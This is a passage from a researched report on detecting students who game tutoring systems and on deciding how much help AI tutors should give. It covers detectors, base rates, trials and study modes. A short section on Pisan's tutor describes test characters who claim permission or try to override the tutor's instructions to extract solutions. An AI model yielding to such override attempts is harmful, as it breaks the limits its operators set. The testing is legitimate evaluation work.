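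Expert rules can also fail when used with a different tutor. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied Paquette's rules to 129 students using another algebra tutor. The rules flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier work, and students who were flagged more often learned about as much as the others (correlation −0.02).

The cause was the format of the tasks. Students triggered the rules far more often when they chose from drop-down menus than when they typed. In one version of the tutor, the menu tasks came last, and stronger students appeared to game more because they reached those tasks sooner. For example, if every student triggers the rules on 30% of menu steps and 5% of typed steps, a student whose steps are 80% menus will have a gaming rate of 25%, and one whose steps are 20% menus will have a rate of 10%, even though both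 behave the same way on each type of step.

Huang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how much each student games compared with what is normal for the same kind of task. The corrected measure was more strongly linked to poor learning in three datasets. However, they had used that link to judge the measure's validity while developing it, so the result is not independent evidence that gaming harms learning.

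A detector can also become less reliable while it stays in the same tutor, because the tutor's interface and the way it logs actions change over time. Researchers call this decline detector rot. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, by Levin, Baker and colleagues, examines whether a detector is still reliable after ten years or more. Vanacore and colleagues chose the expert rules for their study partly because complex models are more prone to detector rot.

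### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some students game the system and still learn the material. Baker and colleagues therefore divided gamers into those whose gaming was associated with poor learning ("gamed-hurt") and those whose gaming was not ("gamed-not-hurt"). Training a detector on the first group alone made it much better at telling the two apart. Its A′ for this distinction was 0.96 within the original classes.

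The frequency of gaming is a poor measure of harm. Students in the second year of the study gamed 88% more often than those in the first, but a smaller share of the gamers learned poorly. This is probably because the harm depends on which steps a student skips. A student who can already choose the scale of a graph loses nothing by clicking through that step, but one who games the steps they don't understand never practises them.

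The distinction between harmful and harmless gaming transfers between lessons even less well than the detector itself. When Baker and colleagues applied the geometry detector to the scatterplot lesson, its A′ for separating the two was 0.41, no better than chance. The name "gamed-hurt" also implies that gaming hurt these students' learning, which the data can't establish. They gamed and learned little, but something else, such as having given up on mathematics, could have caused both.

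### Why most flags can be wrong

Gaming is rare in most tutors, so even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags someone. Suppose that 3% of intervals are gaming, as in the 2004 study, and that a detector catches 70% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 10,000 intervals it would produce these results:

| | Intervals | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming | 300 | 210 |
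| Not gaming | 9,700 | 485 |
| Total | 10,000 | 695 |

Only 210 of the 695 flags, or 30%, are right. If a third of the intervals were gaming, about 87% of the same detector's flags would be right. A developer who moves a detector to a new setting therefore needs to know how common gaming is there as well as how accurate the detector is.

A′ hides this problem because it always compares one gaming case with one non-gaming case, as if the two were equally common. On the ASSISTments clips, Paquette's combined model had a respectable A′ of 0.83 but a kappa of only 0.24.

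One remedy is to wait for a second flag. If a student's behaviour stays the same over two intervals and the detector's errors are independent, two flags in a row are right about 86% of the time, though the detector then catches only about half of the gaming. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the student who struggles with rounding will struggle again on the next problem and trigger the same rule.

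The longer a detector watches people, the more likely it is to flag them at least once. Vanacore and colleagues applied the expert rules to 402 ASSISTments students and found gaming in 4.6% of 20-second clips, but at least once in 94% of students. The students averaged about 224 clips each. Over that many clips, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per clip would flag 89% of students who never gamed. Kobler and colleagues cite the 94% figure in their study of university chatbots as the share of students who game.

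### Language models reading the logs

Text replays are written for people to read, so a language model might be able to label them without any training data. Maier and Baker (2025) tried this in *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ASSISTments clips. The prompt defined gaming and gave six labelled examples, and some versions added ten of Paquette's patterns.

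The best kappa was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4, compared with 0.26 for the expert rules. Including the patterns helped GPT-3.5, but also asking it to explain its answer removed much of the gain.

In its best run, GPT-3.5 caught 61% of the 59 gaming clips and raised false alarms on 20% of the other 991. That is about 36 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, so only 15% of its flags were right. Its accuracy was 79%, lower than the 94% that a program would have scored if it never flagged a clip.

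Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do. Maier and Baker suspect that the models' training data contained little that looks like a timed list of clicks, and they suggest trying models that reason better. Any new test should report the share of flags that are correct.

### Why students game

Baker and colleagues suggested in 2004 that some students may game the system because they care about finishing rather than learning, while others may have decided that they can't do the work and so game the steps they find hardest. They thought lack of interest in the subject was an unlikely explanation, because the students who gamed most spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, almost the same as the students who never gamed (14%).

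This seems to conflict with the explanation that best fits the Help Tutor trials, that students abuse hints partly because they are indifferent. But a student who is indifferent to geometry may still want to finish the lesson, and gaming the system is a faster way to do that than chatting. A count of off-task behaviour can't rule that out, particularly when it covers only eight students.

In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked ten university students to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 (33%) involved gaming.

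| | Gaming clips | Other clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of words spoken | 105 | 74 |
| Read or restated information from the tutor | 46% | 24% |
| Said what they planned to do | 21% | 27% |
| Noticed an error | 26% | 19% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who game the system are still thinking, but are reacting to the tutor instead of planning. One student read aloud a hint about where to put a number, said "Let's see what that means", and typed the number in.

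That conclusion is plausible, but much of the table follows from how the researchers defined gaming. They looked for hint abuse and repeated guessing, so gaming clips contain more hints to read aloud and more errors to notice. The difference in planning would be more informative, but it comes from about 8 of 39 gaming clips and 21 of 78 others. The paper reports it as highly significant, with an odds ratio of 0.55 and a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55, which is too narrow to be believable with so few clips.

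A lesson's design may affect gaming more than the student's characteristics do. A 2009 study by Baker and colleagues compared lessons in the Algebra Cognitive Tutor on 79 features, and the best model explained 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as earlier models based on students' characteristics. With only 22 lessons and 79 features, some of the associations probably arose by chance. Other data also suggest that the lesson matters. The correlation between how often students gamed in Baker's scatterplot lesson and how often they gamed in geometry was only 0.22. In the ASSISTments data, students gamed more on questions that asked them to tick every correct option than on questions that needed a number.

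### Delays, graphs and a disapproving dog

Designers first tried to make gaming harder. Cognitive Tutors have several levels of hints partly because students overused an earlier feature that gave them the answer on demand. When students clicked through the levels, some designers added a two-second delay between hints, and students found new ways of gaming. Such a delay is also a small deterrent, because it adds only 12 seconds to the time it takes to reach the last of seven hints.

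Longer delays have had mixed results. Vanacore and colleagues describe a 2005 trial in which Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn held back hints for ten seconds and advised students to ask only when they needed to. Students used fewer hints and did about equally well overall. Those who knew least at the start may have done better, but the trial was too small to tell. In two other studies, showing students graphs of their own behaviour reduced gaming, but neither study measured learning.

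Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that blocking one method of gaming after another could become an arms race and hinder the majority of students, who use help properly. When a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. Students can evade detectors too, for example by waiting six seconds if the tutor penalizes guesses made within five.

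Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog that Baker and colleagues tested in 2006, used a detector of gaming to decide how to react to each student. Scooter looked pleased when a student worked properly and unhappy when the student gamed the system, and it gave students who gamed extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

Observers saw 33% of students gaming in the ordinary tutor and 18% in the version with Scooter (p = 0.07). There was no overall gain in learning. However, the third of Scooter's students who got the most extra exercises started behind the rest and caught up by the post-test. Vanacore and colleagues describe the trial as showing a significant reduction in gaming and a positive effect on learning, which overstates both results.

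The most interesting result is that these students caught up, because heavy gamers in the 2004 study stayed well behind. But students got the extra exercises by gaming, so they weren't randomly chosen. Students with the lowest pre-test scores also tend to improve the most, partly because some of them just had a bad day. And Scooter combined the dog's reactions with the exercises, so the trial can't show whether the extra practice would have helped just as much without the dog.

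The fall in gaming is uncertain too. If the two groups were the same size, those percentages and that p-value imply only about fifty students in each. The observers could presumably see the dog on the screen, and knowing which version a student was using may have affected what they recorded.

### Changing the lesson instead

If lesson design causes gaming, designers could reduce it by improving the lesson, without detecting or confronting anyone. LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop* lists lesson features that predicted more gaming in the 2009 study, including toolbar icons with no obvious meaning, no indication of where to begin, the same number standing for several different things, and hints about abstract principles.

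The last of these complicates the design of hint sequences. Tutors usually begin with general hints so that students have to do some of the thinking, but general hints may drive students to click through to the answer.

Students also gamed more when the problems had no extra text to make them interesting. Such text might make it harder for students to apply what they learn in other contexts, so LearnLab planned a trial with three versions of a heavily gamed algebra lesson. The first was the original, the second had fewer abstract hints and a giant arrow showing where to go next, and the third had these changes plus extra text. LearnLab's page includes the plan but no results.

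A larger trial tested whether games would help. Vanacore and colleagues analysed data from 1,976 seventh-grade students randomly assigned to one of four algebra programs for nine half-hour sessions. Two were versions of ASSISTments, one with hints and feedback available immediately and the other with both withheld until the end of each problem set. The other two were games. In *From Here to There!*, students drag symbols to turn one expression into another, and in *DragonBox* they solve a disguised equation to free a dragon from a box.

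The researchers could measure gaming only among students who used the version of ASSISTments with immediate help. They used those students' earlier test scores and other background data to work out which of them were prone to gaming, then estimated the same tendency for everyone else. The table gives each program's effect on the algebra post-test compared with immediate help, in standard deviations. The last column gives the effect, calculated from the study's equation, for a student one unit above average in tendency to game, a level that only about 5% of students exceeded.

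| Program | Average student | Student very prone to gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help after each problem set | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| *From Here to There!* | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| *DragonBox* | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Holding back help probably hurt the average student and made no difference to those most prone to gaming the system. Only a few of the most extreme cases might have benefited. *DragonBox* probably helped students whether or not they were prone to gaming the system, while the other game may have made things worse for those who were. Vanacore and colleagues had predicted that both games would help students prone to gaming the system. They mention an earlier study in which another educational game reduced this behavior and improved learning, so the particular game seems to matter more than whether a lesson is a game.

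These differences between students are uncertain. The model gives a 90% probability that holding back help is less harmful, or more useful, to students who are more prone to gaming. The tendency to game was also closely tied to low state test scores, and the analysis didn't allow the programs' effects to vary separately with those scores. The apparent difference between gamers and other students could therefore be a difference between weak and strong students.

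### Gaming in open dialogue

None of the detectors described so far would work on an ordinary conversation with an assistant, because it has no hint levels to click through and no boxes that turn green. Users can still game a study mode that offers guidance before answers, by replying "I don't know" until the assistant gives the answer or by guessing repeatedly until it confirms a guess. More generally, users may misstate their expertise to change the responses they get.

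Moving even slightly towards free text required new labels. In *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation*, Zhang, Baker and McLaren (2025) studied a mathematics game that asked students to explain their answers. The game accepted any response with at least four words, one of them from a list of relevant terms, so some students entered "It will be 7.1", then "It will be 7.2", then "It will be 7.3". The researchers wrote new criteria based on changes in meaning between attempts, and two people labelled 1,465 sets of responses, of which 8.9% were gaming.

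A classifier trained on these labels reached a kappa of 0.56. GPT-4 Turbo, given only the criteria and some examples, reached 0.36. Only about a third of its flags were right, and it raised 169 false alarms, almost four times as many as the classifier. It tended to flag students who merely mentioned hints, including one who wrote, "Always remember to use the hint button."

Newer models do better on some related judgments. Kobler and colleagues had GPT-5 find each point where a chatbot offered guidance and classify what the student did next. Demanding the answer counted as one act of resistance, and ignoring the guidance counted as half. If a chatbot offers guidance ten times and the student demands the answer twice and ignores the guidance three times, the resistance score is 0.35. GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67, and two human raters agreed with each other about equally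 well (a weighted kappa of 0.64). But resisting guidance isn't the same as gaming, since a student who ignores a hint may already understand it or find it useless.

Developers could also test a tutor on simulated students who game the system before any real students use it. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) bases its simulated students' behavior on familiar signs of gaming in student logs, such as rapid guessing and excessive use of hints. Such tests can show how a tutor responds to known tricks, but not which new ones real students will invent in response to it, as they did when hints were delayed.

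A developer can reuse the procedure for building a gaming detector, but not the detector. For each new setting, people have to label real conversations again. The developer then has to test the detector on users whose conversations weren't used to build it and measure what share of its flags are correct. Labelling is worthwhile only where the user has said they want to learn.

When most flags are likely to be wrong, the assistant's response to a flag should barely inconvenience an innocent user. Suppose the job applicant from the previous section, who wants to learn spreadsheet formulas, sends three guesses in ten seconds. The assistant could ask which part of the formula looks up the price. An applicant who knows can answer in a few words and carry on, while one who was guessing has to consider the part they skipped. Accusing the applicant of gaming the system would offend someone who knew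 the answer, and would teach a guesser to slow down to avoid being flagged.

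## Deciding how much help to give

When a student is stuck, a tutor can give the answer, give part of it, or leave the student to work it out. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this choice the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving information saves time and prevents errors, but it can also let the student skip recalling and combining what they already know, and much of the learning comes from that work.

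The Cognitive Tutors compromise by telling students immediately whether a step is right but withholding the solution until they ask for it. In 2008, Koedinger, Aleven and two colleagues expressed the trade-off as a formula for how much a person learns per minute of practice:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{pS_b + (1-p)F_b}{pS_c + (1-p)F_c}$$

Here p is the chance that the learner succeeds at a step, S_b and F_b are how much they learn from a success and from a failure, and S_c and F_c are how long each takes. Help raises the chance of success, but the learner learns less from each success.

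Suppose that a success takes two minutes and a failure six. A failure teaches 1 unit, while a success teaches 10 units without help, 7 after a hint and 2 after reading the answer. With these invented numbers, the formula gives:

| Help | Beginner's chance of success | Beginner's learning per minute | Advanced student's chance of success | Advanced student's learning per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
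| None | 20% | 0.5 | 90% | 3.8 |
| A hint | 60% | 1.3 | 95% | 3.0 |
| The answer | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

The beginner learns fastest with a hint and the advanced student with no help. Even being given the answer is better for the beginner than getting no help, because without help they spend most of their time failing. A developer can get the chances and the times from logs but needs later tests to find out how much a single step teaches, which makes the formula difficult to use.

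### Why the right amount depends on the person

Support that helps novices can hinder people who know more. Slava Kalyuga and other researchers who study the limits of working memory call this the expertise reversal effect.

In a 1998 experiment, Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some got diagrams with explanations and others got the diagrams alone. At first, the trainees with explanations did better, by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operating and troubleshooting the circuits and 1.89 on a test of finding faults. After intensive training, the trainees with the diagrams alone did better, by 0.44 and 0.88.

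Kalyuga's explanation is that a beginner can't understand the diagram without the text, while someone who already understands it still has to read the text and match it to what they know, which uses up attention. The experienced trainees also rated the bare diagrams as easier to work with.

The groups in this experiment were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Training also doesn't always reverse the advantage of worked examples. In a later experiment on programming industrial controllers, worked examples outperformed problem solving by 0.90 standard deviations at first and by 0.23 after training.

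The theory of learning styles also holds that different types of people, such as visual and auditory learners, need different teaching. In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues argued that to support this, researchers would have to sort learners by style, assign them at random to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. They would then have to find that the best method for one type differed from the best method for another. Pashler and colleagues found few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the theory.

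So there is no good reason to expect a user to learn better because an assistant has stored "visual learner" in its memory and acts on it. The assistant can still draw diagrams for someone who likes them.

Prior knowledge does show the pattern that Pashler and colleagues asked for. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People who knew little about a subject learned 0.505 standard deviations more with high support than with low support, while people who knew a lot learned 0.428 standard deviations more with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

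According to *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, worked examples seem to help advanced learners as well as novices in less structured subjects such as legal and clinical reasoning, possibly because those skills take longer to acquire. Many requests to an assistant, such as how to structure an argument or handle a difficult client, are closer to those subjects than to structured ones such as wiring diagrams.

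### How good the estimate has to be

The two figures from the meta-analysis give a rough estimate of when adapting is worthwhile. Suppose half of an assistant's learners are novices and half are experts. If it gives everyone high support, the novices lose nothing and the experts lose 0.428, an average loss of 0.21. If it adapts but misjudges a quarter of each group, the average loss is 0.25 × (0.505 + 0.428)/2, or 0.12. Adapting is better as long as the assistant judges more than 54% of learners correctly.

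If 80% of the learners are novices, however, the average loss is 0.09 when everyone gets high support and 0.12 when the assistant adapts with the same error rate. The assistant would have to classify roughly 83% of people correctly before adapting did better. Real learners don't fall neatly into two groups, but even so, when most people need the same thing, acting on a mediocre estimate of what each one knows can be worse than not adapting.

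Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction*, tested adaptation with first-year accounting students. In one version of the lesson, students worked out a problem in several intermediate spreadsheet cells before combining the results. In the other, they wrote a single formula. In the first experiment, with 171 students, those who knew more did better with the single formula, while for those who knew less the difference wasn't statistically significant.

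In the second experiment, students who were given the version that suited their score on a short pre-test did better than students who were given a version at random. This is encouraging because the adaptation was simple, with one test at the start and no changes afterwards. But random assignment is a weak comparison, since it gives about half of the stronger students the version that holds them back. The first experiment doesn't rule out that giving everyone the single formula would have worked almost as well as matching.

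### Offering help that nobody asked for

A system that can start a conversation has to decide when to interrupt. Microsoft's Lumière project, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues began in 1993 and described in a 1998 paper, treated that decision as a calculation of benefits and drawbacks.

The team first had experts watch people use Excel and give them advice. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but seldom with certainty. Bad advice wasted people's time, because they took it seriously and tried to apply it.

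Lumière used a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to the signs they produce, to estimate the probability that a person needed help with each of a range of tasks. The signs included searching through menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing a command and the words the person typed when asking for help. The estimate also drew on a profile of the person's competence. Lumière offered help only if the expected benefit outweighed the disruption.

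In the simplest case, an offer is worth making when

$$p \times B > C$$

where p is the probability that the person needs the help, B is what they gain if they do, and C is the cost of the interruption to anyone who gets it. Suppose that the help would save a novice two minutes and that reading the offer takes ten seconds. If there is a 30% chance that the novice is stuck, the expected gain is 0.30 × 120 − 10 = 26 seconds, so the system should make the offer. At a 5% chance it loses four seconds on average and should stay quiet. The break-even point is 10/120, or about 8%.

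The same help saves only 30 seconds for an expert who would have solved the problem in that time, so the system should wait until it is more than 33% sure. If the interruption also breaks the expert's concentration and takes 20 seconds in total, the system should wait until it is 67% sure.

Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, with Office 97. It used Lumière's methods to interpret users' questions but left out much of the rest. It kept no lasting profile of the user's skills, used only a short span of recent actions, and didn't combine those actions with the user's words. The character appeared with tips according to fairly simple rules instead of the calculation of expected benefit. Horvitz later wrote that his team had worried this would distract people.

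Without a user profile, a program that offers help with letters can't take into account that the user has written fifty and dismissed the offer every time, though each dismissal should lower p. The Office Assistant's unpopularity is therefore evidence against using simple rules to decide when to interrupt people, but we can't infer from it whether users would have liked the full system.

Lumière also counted help as a benefit whenever the person needed it. But a correct and timely answer can hinder someone who is trying to learn, which makes B negative.

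### What assistants give by default

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, measured how much help an assistant gives when nobody has told it how to teach. They studied conversations from a university AI course in which 203 students had access to GPT-4o-mini for their programming assignments in 2024 and 2025. The model's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The researchers rated 14,637 of its responses on a five-level scale.

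| Level | What the response does | Share of responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution the student can use directly | 55.2% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Hinting | Points to a concept, a function or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |

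The model almost never gave the kind of hint a Cognitive Tutor starts with. Even when students asked conceptual questions, its average response fell between explaining and solving.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini itself to rate the responses, and it agreed with human raters only 75% of the time. Most of the disagreements were between the top two levels, so they hardly affect the finding that over 95% of responses were at those levels. When it confused the two, it usually labeled a solution as an explanation, so the true share of solutions is probably above 55%. The study covers one course and one small, old model, and newer assistants may behave differently.

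Students who got more help on average did not do clearly better or worse on three exams taken without the assistant. Lee and colleagues found that adding the average level of help to their predictions of exam scores explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation, which could be due to chance. But nearly all the students got about the same amount of help, so comparing them can't show what would happen to students who had to do more of the work themselves.

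Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, looked at what students in the same course wrote after an LLM tutor's response. They counted a message as productive if, for example, the student applied the response, asked a meaningful follow-up question or checked their work. Productive messages were least common after short direct answers (62.7%) and most common after feedback on the student's own work (82.4%).

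This is weak evidence against giving solutions. Responses that were mainly code were in a separate category, and students followed those up productively 78.1% of the time, slightly more often than they did after a hint (76.9%). The differences between styles of response were also small, and they partly reflect what students had asked for. A student who asks whether their code is right has already done some work, so their next message is likely to be productive whatever the assistant replies.

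Abrar and colleagues found that the style of the response mattered least for conceptual questions and most when a request showed signs of overload. In demanding requests for code, for instance, confusion fell more often after step-by-step guidance. These findings don't show whether students learned more, because testing that requires trials that assign people different kinds of help.

### Trials that change the help

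Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these trials with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took a test without any aids. During practice, some classes used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

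| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Later test, compared with books and notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The practice scores are a poor guide to learning. Students with the hint-giving tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but on the test they did about as well as students who had no AI, so the tutor avoided the harm without producing a measurable benefit.

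The two versions differed in more than their willingness to give answers. The tutor's instructions included teachers' solutions and common student mistakes. The ordinary version lacked these notes and solved the problems correctly only about half the time. Its mistakes may have caused some of the harm. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would help users during practice but might also give them less reason to check its work.

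The students didn't notice the harm. Those who had used ordinary GPT-4 didn't think they had done worse on the test, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better.

Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, taken without the assistant, while the others averaged 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

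Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix errors, generally scored below 40%. Those who asked conceptual questions, or had the assistant generate code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood it, scored 65% or more. Each group had only two to seven members, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, some of the people who scored well had received complete code. People can learn from a complete answer if they then work to understand it, as the geometry students who thought about their bottom-out hints also seem to have done.

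Other trials have had better results with AI, usually with systems built for teaching. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students had one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class. Their median gain from pre-test to post-test was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent 49 minutes on that lesson, compared with 60 in class.

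The researchers wrote the solutions into the tutor's instructions and told it to reveal one step at a time. But they compared the tutor with a class, not with an ordinary chatbot, so the benefit may come from working at one's own pace with instant feedback as much as from holding back the answer. The students took the test right after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

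In a 2024 trial with 900 human tutors, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford gave some of them Tutor CoPilot, an AI program that suggested what to say next. These tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers than the others. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among students of the lowest-rated tutors.

In the other trial, 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help by chat on the Eedi mathematics platform. Some chatted with a human tutor. Others chatted with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a human tutor checked its messages before sending them. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone. The tutors sent 76.4% of the model's messages with almost no changes.

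The Turkish and Anthropic trials are fairly strong evidence that unrestricted help can reduce what people learn from practice. How much an assistant should hold back is far less clear, because none of these trials compared several levels of help from the same system and tested people later. The trials also used much weaker models than the best available in late 2026.

### Study modes and a tutor built to withhold answers

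The main assistants each introduced a setting for learners in 2025. ChatGPT's study mode asks about the user's goals and level, gives guiding questions and hints, and checks the user's understanding. At launch, OpenAI described it as a set of instructions to the model and warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent. Users could switch it off at any point in a conversation.

Anthropic first offered a learning mode for Claude to universities and later opened it to everyone. The mode tends to respond to a problem by asking how the user would approach it. A version in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes most of a program but leaves some pieces for the user to fill in, like a worked example with a missing step. Google's Guided Learning in Gemini breaks a subject into steps, with questions, pictures and quizzes.

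A mode that consists of instructions works only if the model keeps following them when a frustrated user asks for something else. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses that uses a mechanism outside the model to limit help. The tutor has eight levels of help. The lowest only encourages the student. At higher levels, the tutor points to a concept, asks a leading question about the next step, describes an approach in words, or works through a different problem. The second-highest level gives code with the key lines left blank, and the highest gives the complete solution, which only an instructor can unlock.

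Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest rung the tutor may use, based mainly on the student's record of mastered topics. Students who have mastered fewer topics get a higher limit, as the expertise reversal effect would suggest. A second program then removes any solution code from the reply, and another language model checks risky replies before the student sees them.

Tying help to mastery caused a problem during testing. When strong students pasted in faulty code and asked what was wrong, their limit on help was so low that the tutor couldn't give them a useful hint. Pisan therefore set a minimum level of help for anyone who asks about their code, whatever their record. A person can know a topic well and still be stuck on one line of code, and an estimate of their mastery of the whole topic won't show that.

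The tests used four scripted characters in place of students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding the code, one claimed to have permission, and one tried to override the tutor's instructions. In the first run, the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests, and the tutor was scored as staying within its limits only 54% of the time. About half of the apparent violations were scoring errors, so the true figure was about 77%. After several rounds of corrections, the tutor stayed within its limits every time and the checking model sent back none of the replies to honest requests.

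A perfect score is weaker evidence on a test this small. Each run had about two dozen exchanges, and even if all of them had tested the limit, a tutor that broke it 12% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. The corrections also came from failures in the same scripted conversations. Pisan does not claim that students learn more with the tutor and plans a trial with a test two weeks after the lesson.

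One of the last failures Pisan corrected was the tutor telling a student that they had typed "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". That gives away the exercise in a programming course, but it would be the best possible reply to a programmer trying to get a payroll system running again.

### A decision procedure

An assistant therefore has to settle the purpose before it considers the person's ability.

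1. *Decide whether the person wants the result or the skill.* Unless a stated goal, a study mode or the terms of a course point to the skill, the assistant should assume that the person wants the result. If the request could easily be either, it can ask one short question.
2. *If they want the result, give it in full.* What the assistant knows about the user should affect the wording and the amount of background, but not whether they get the answer.
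3. *If they want the skill, choose a starting level.* For someone new to the task, this could be a worked example of a similar problem. Someone with partial knowledge could get a hint about the next step, and someone who can nearly do it should try first and get feedback afterwards. When the estimate is weak, it is usually safer to begin with a little too much support and let the first attempts correct it.
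4. *Fade the support.* After a success, the assistant gives less help on the next problem. After two failures in a row, it gives more.
5. *Finish with a problem the person does alone.* Success with help is weak evidence of what they can do without it.

For the job applicant who wants to learn to look up prices in a spreadsheet, the assistant could first show a complete formula for a different table and explain each part. It could then give a formula with the column number missing, and finally a new table with no formula. If the applicant fails twice at the second stage, the assistant should go back to an example. Two failures is a reasonable starting point, but a developer would have to test it.

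Sometimes a person wants both. If the applicant also needs a working price list by this afternoon, the assistant can write it now and set the exercise for tomorrow.

People who want the result may also need to understand some of it. An analyst who has to defend a regression in a meeting needs to know what it assumes, and a developer responsible for AI-written code needs to be able to find its errors. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers with AI fell furthest behind those without it in finding errors. In such cases, the assistant should give the complete answer and explain the parts the person will have to check or justify.

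### Who chooses

One objection to study modes and tutors like Pisan's is that withholding answers is paternalistic. An adult who asks a question and gets another question back may reasonably feel that the assistant has overruled their decision about how to spend their time. The usual reply is that the user can choose the mode. If the job applicant switches on a study mode on Monday, an assistant that gives hints on Tuesday is doing what the applicant asked.

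That works only if the user can see which mode is on and can leave it without arguing. Pisan's tutor doesn't meet this condition, since only the instructor can unlock full solutions. A course can defend that on the teacher's authority, as it would a closed-book exam, but it can't say the student chose the restriction. Students can always open another chatbot, however. Pisan accepts this and counts excessive refusal as a failure, because it drives students to unrestricted tools.

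People may also choose badly, because help during practice can feel like learning, as it did to the Turkish students. When someone leaves a study mode, an assistant can tell them once that they will probably finish sooner but remember less, and then let them decide.

A choice between two modes is also coarse. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, most of them from scientific backgrounds, a five-level slider that changed how complex an answer was. Thirteen liked the control it gave them. With an ordinary chat interface, seven typed the level they wanted.

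Language models didn't always produce five distinct levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five model configurations tested, increased jargon at every step from the simplest version to the most complex for only 46% of questions, though five versions in random order would do so less than 1% of the time. Between the two most complex levels, jargon increased for only 55% of questions, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Six of the participants said that neighbouring levels at the ends of the scale felt much the same. A developer who adds a similar control for the amount of help should check that each setting changes how much of the work is left to the user.

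## Testing whether adaptation does any good

A developer who has built a user model can ask four things about it:

- *Prediction:* does the model forecast the person's next answer?
- *Action:* does the system do anything different because of it?
- *Satisfaction:* do people like the result?
- *Learning:* do they do better later, without help?

Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. For example, most research on knowledge tracing measures how well a model predicts students' answers, although a tutor's purpose is to help students learn.

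A tutor's model of the student can predict better without changing any of the tutor's decisions. For example, if a tutor stops practice on a skill when the estimated probability that the student has mastered it reaches 0.95, a more accurate knowledge-tracing model may reach that threshold after the same number of problems as the old one. Students would then get the same practice as before.

| Student's next answer | Old estimate | New estimate | Tutor's decision with either model |
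| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.90 | Another problem |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.85 | Another problem |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0.40 | Another problem |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 | Another problem |

The new model ranks both students who answered correctly above both who didn't, so AUC rises from 0.75 to 1.00. But all the estimates are below 0.95, so every student gets another problem whichever model the tutor uses. Conversely, Beck and Chang's two reading models had almost the same AUC but required very different amounts of practice.

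According to *Learning Context Matters* (2026), researchers working on language-model tutors often assume that the model will personalise its teaching once it has information about the learner, and don't measure whether the information changes what the tutor plans to teach. Developers can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they ask the same question many times, change only the information about the user, and compare the answers.

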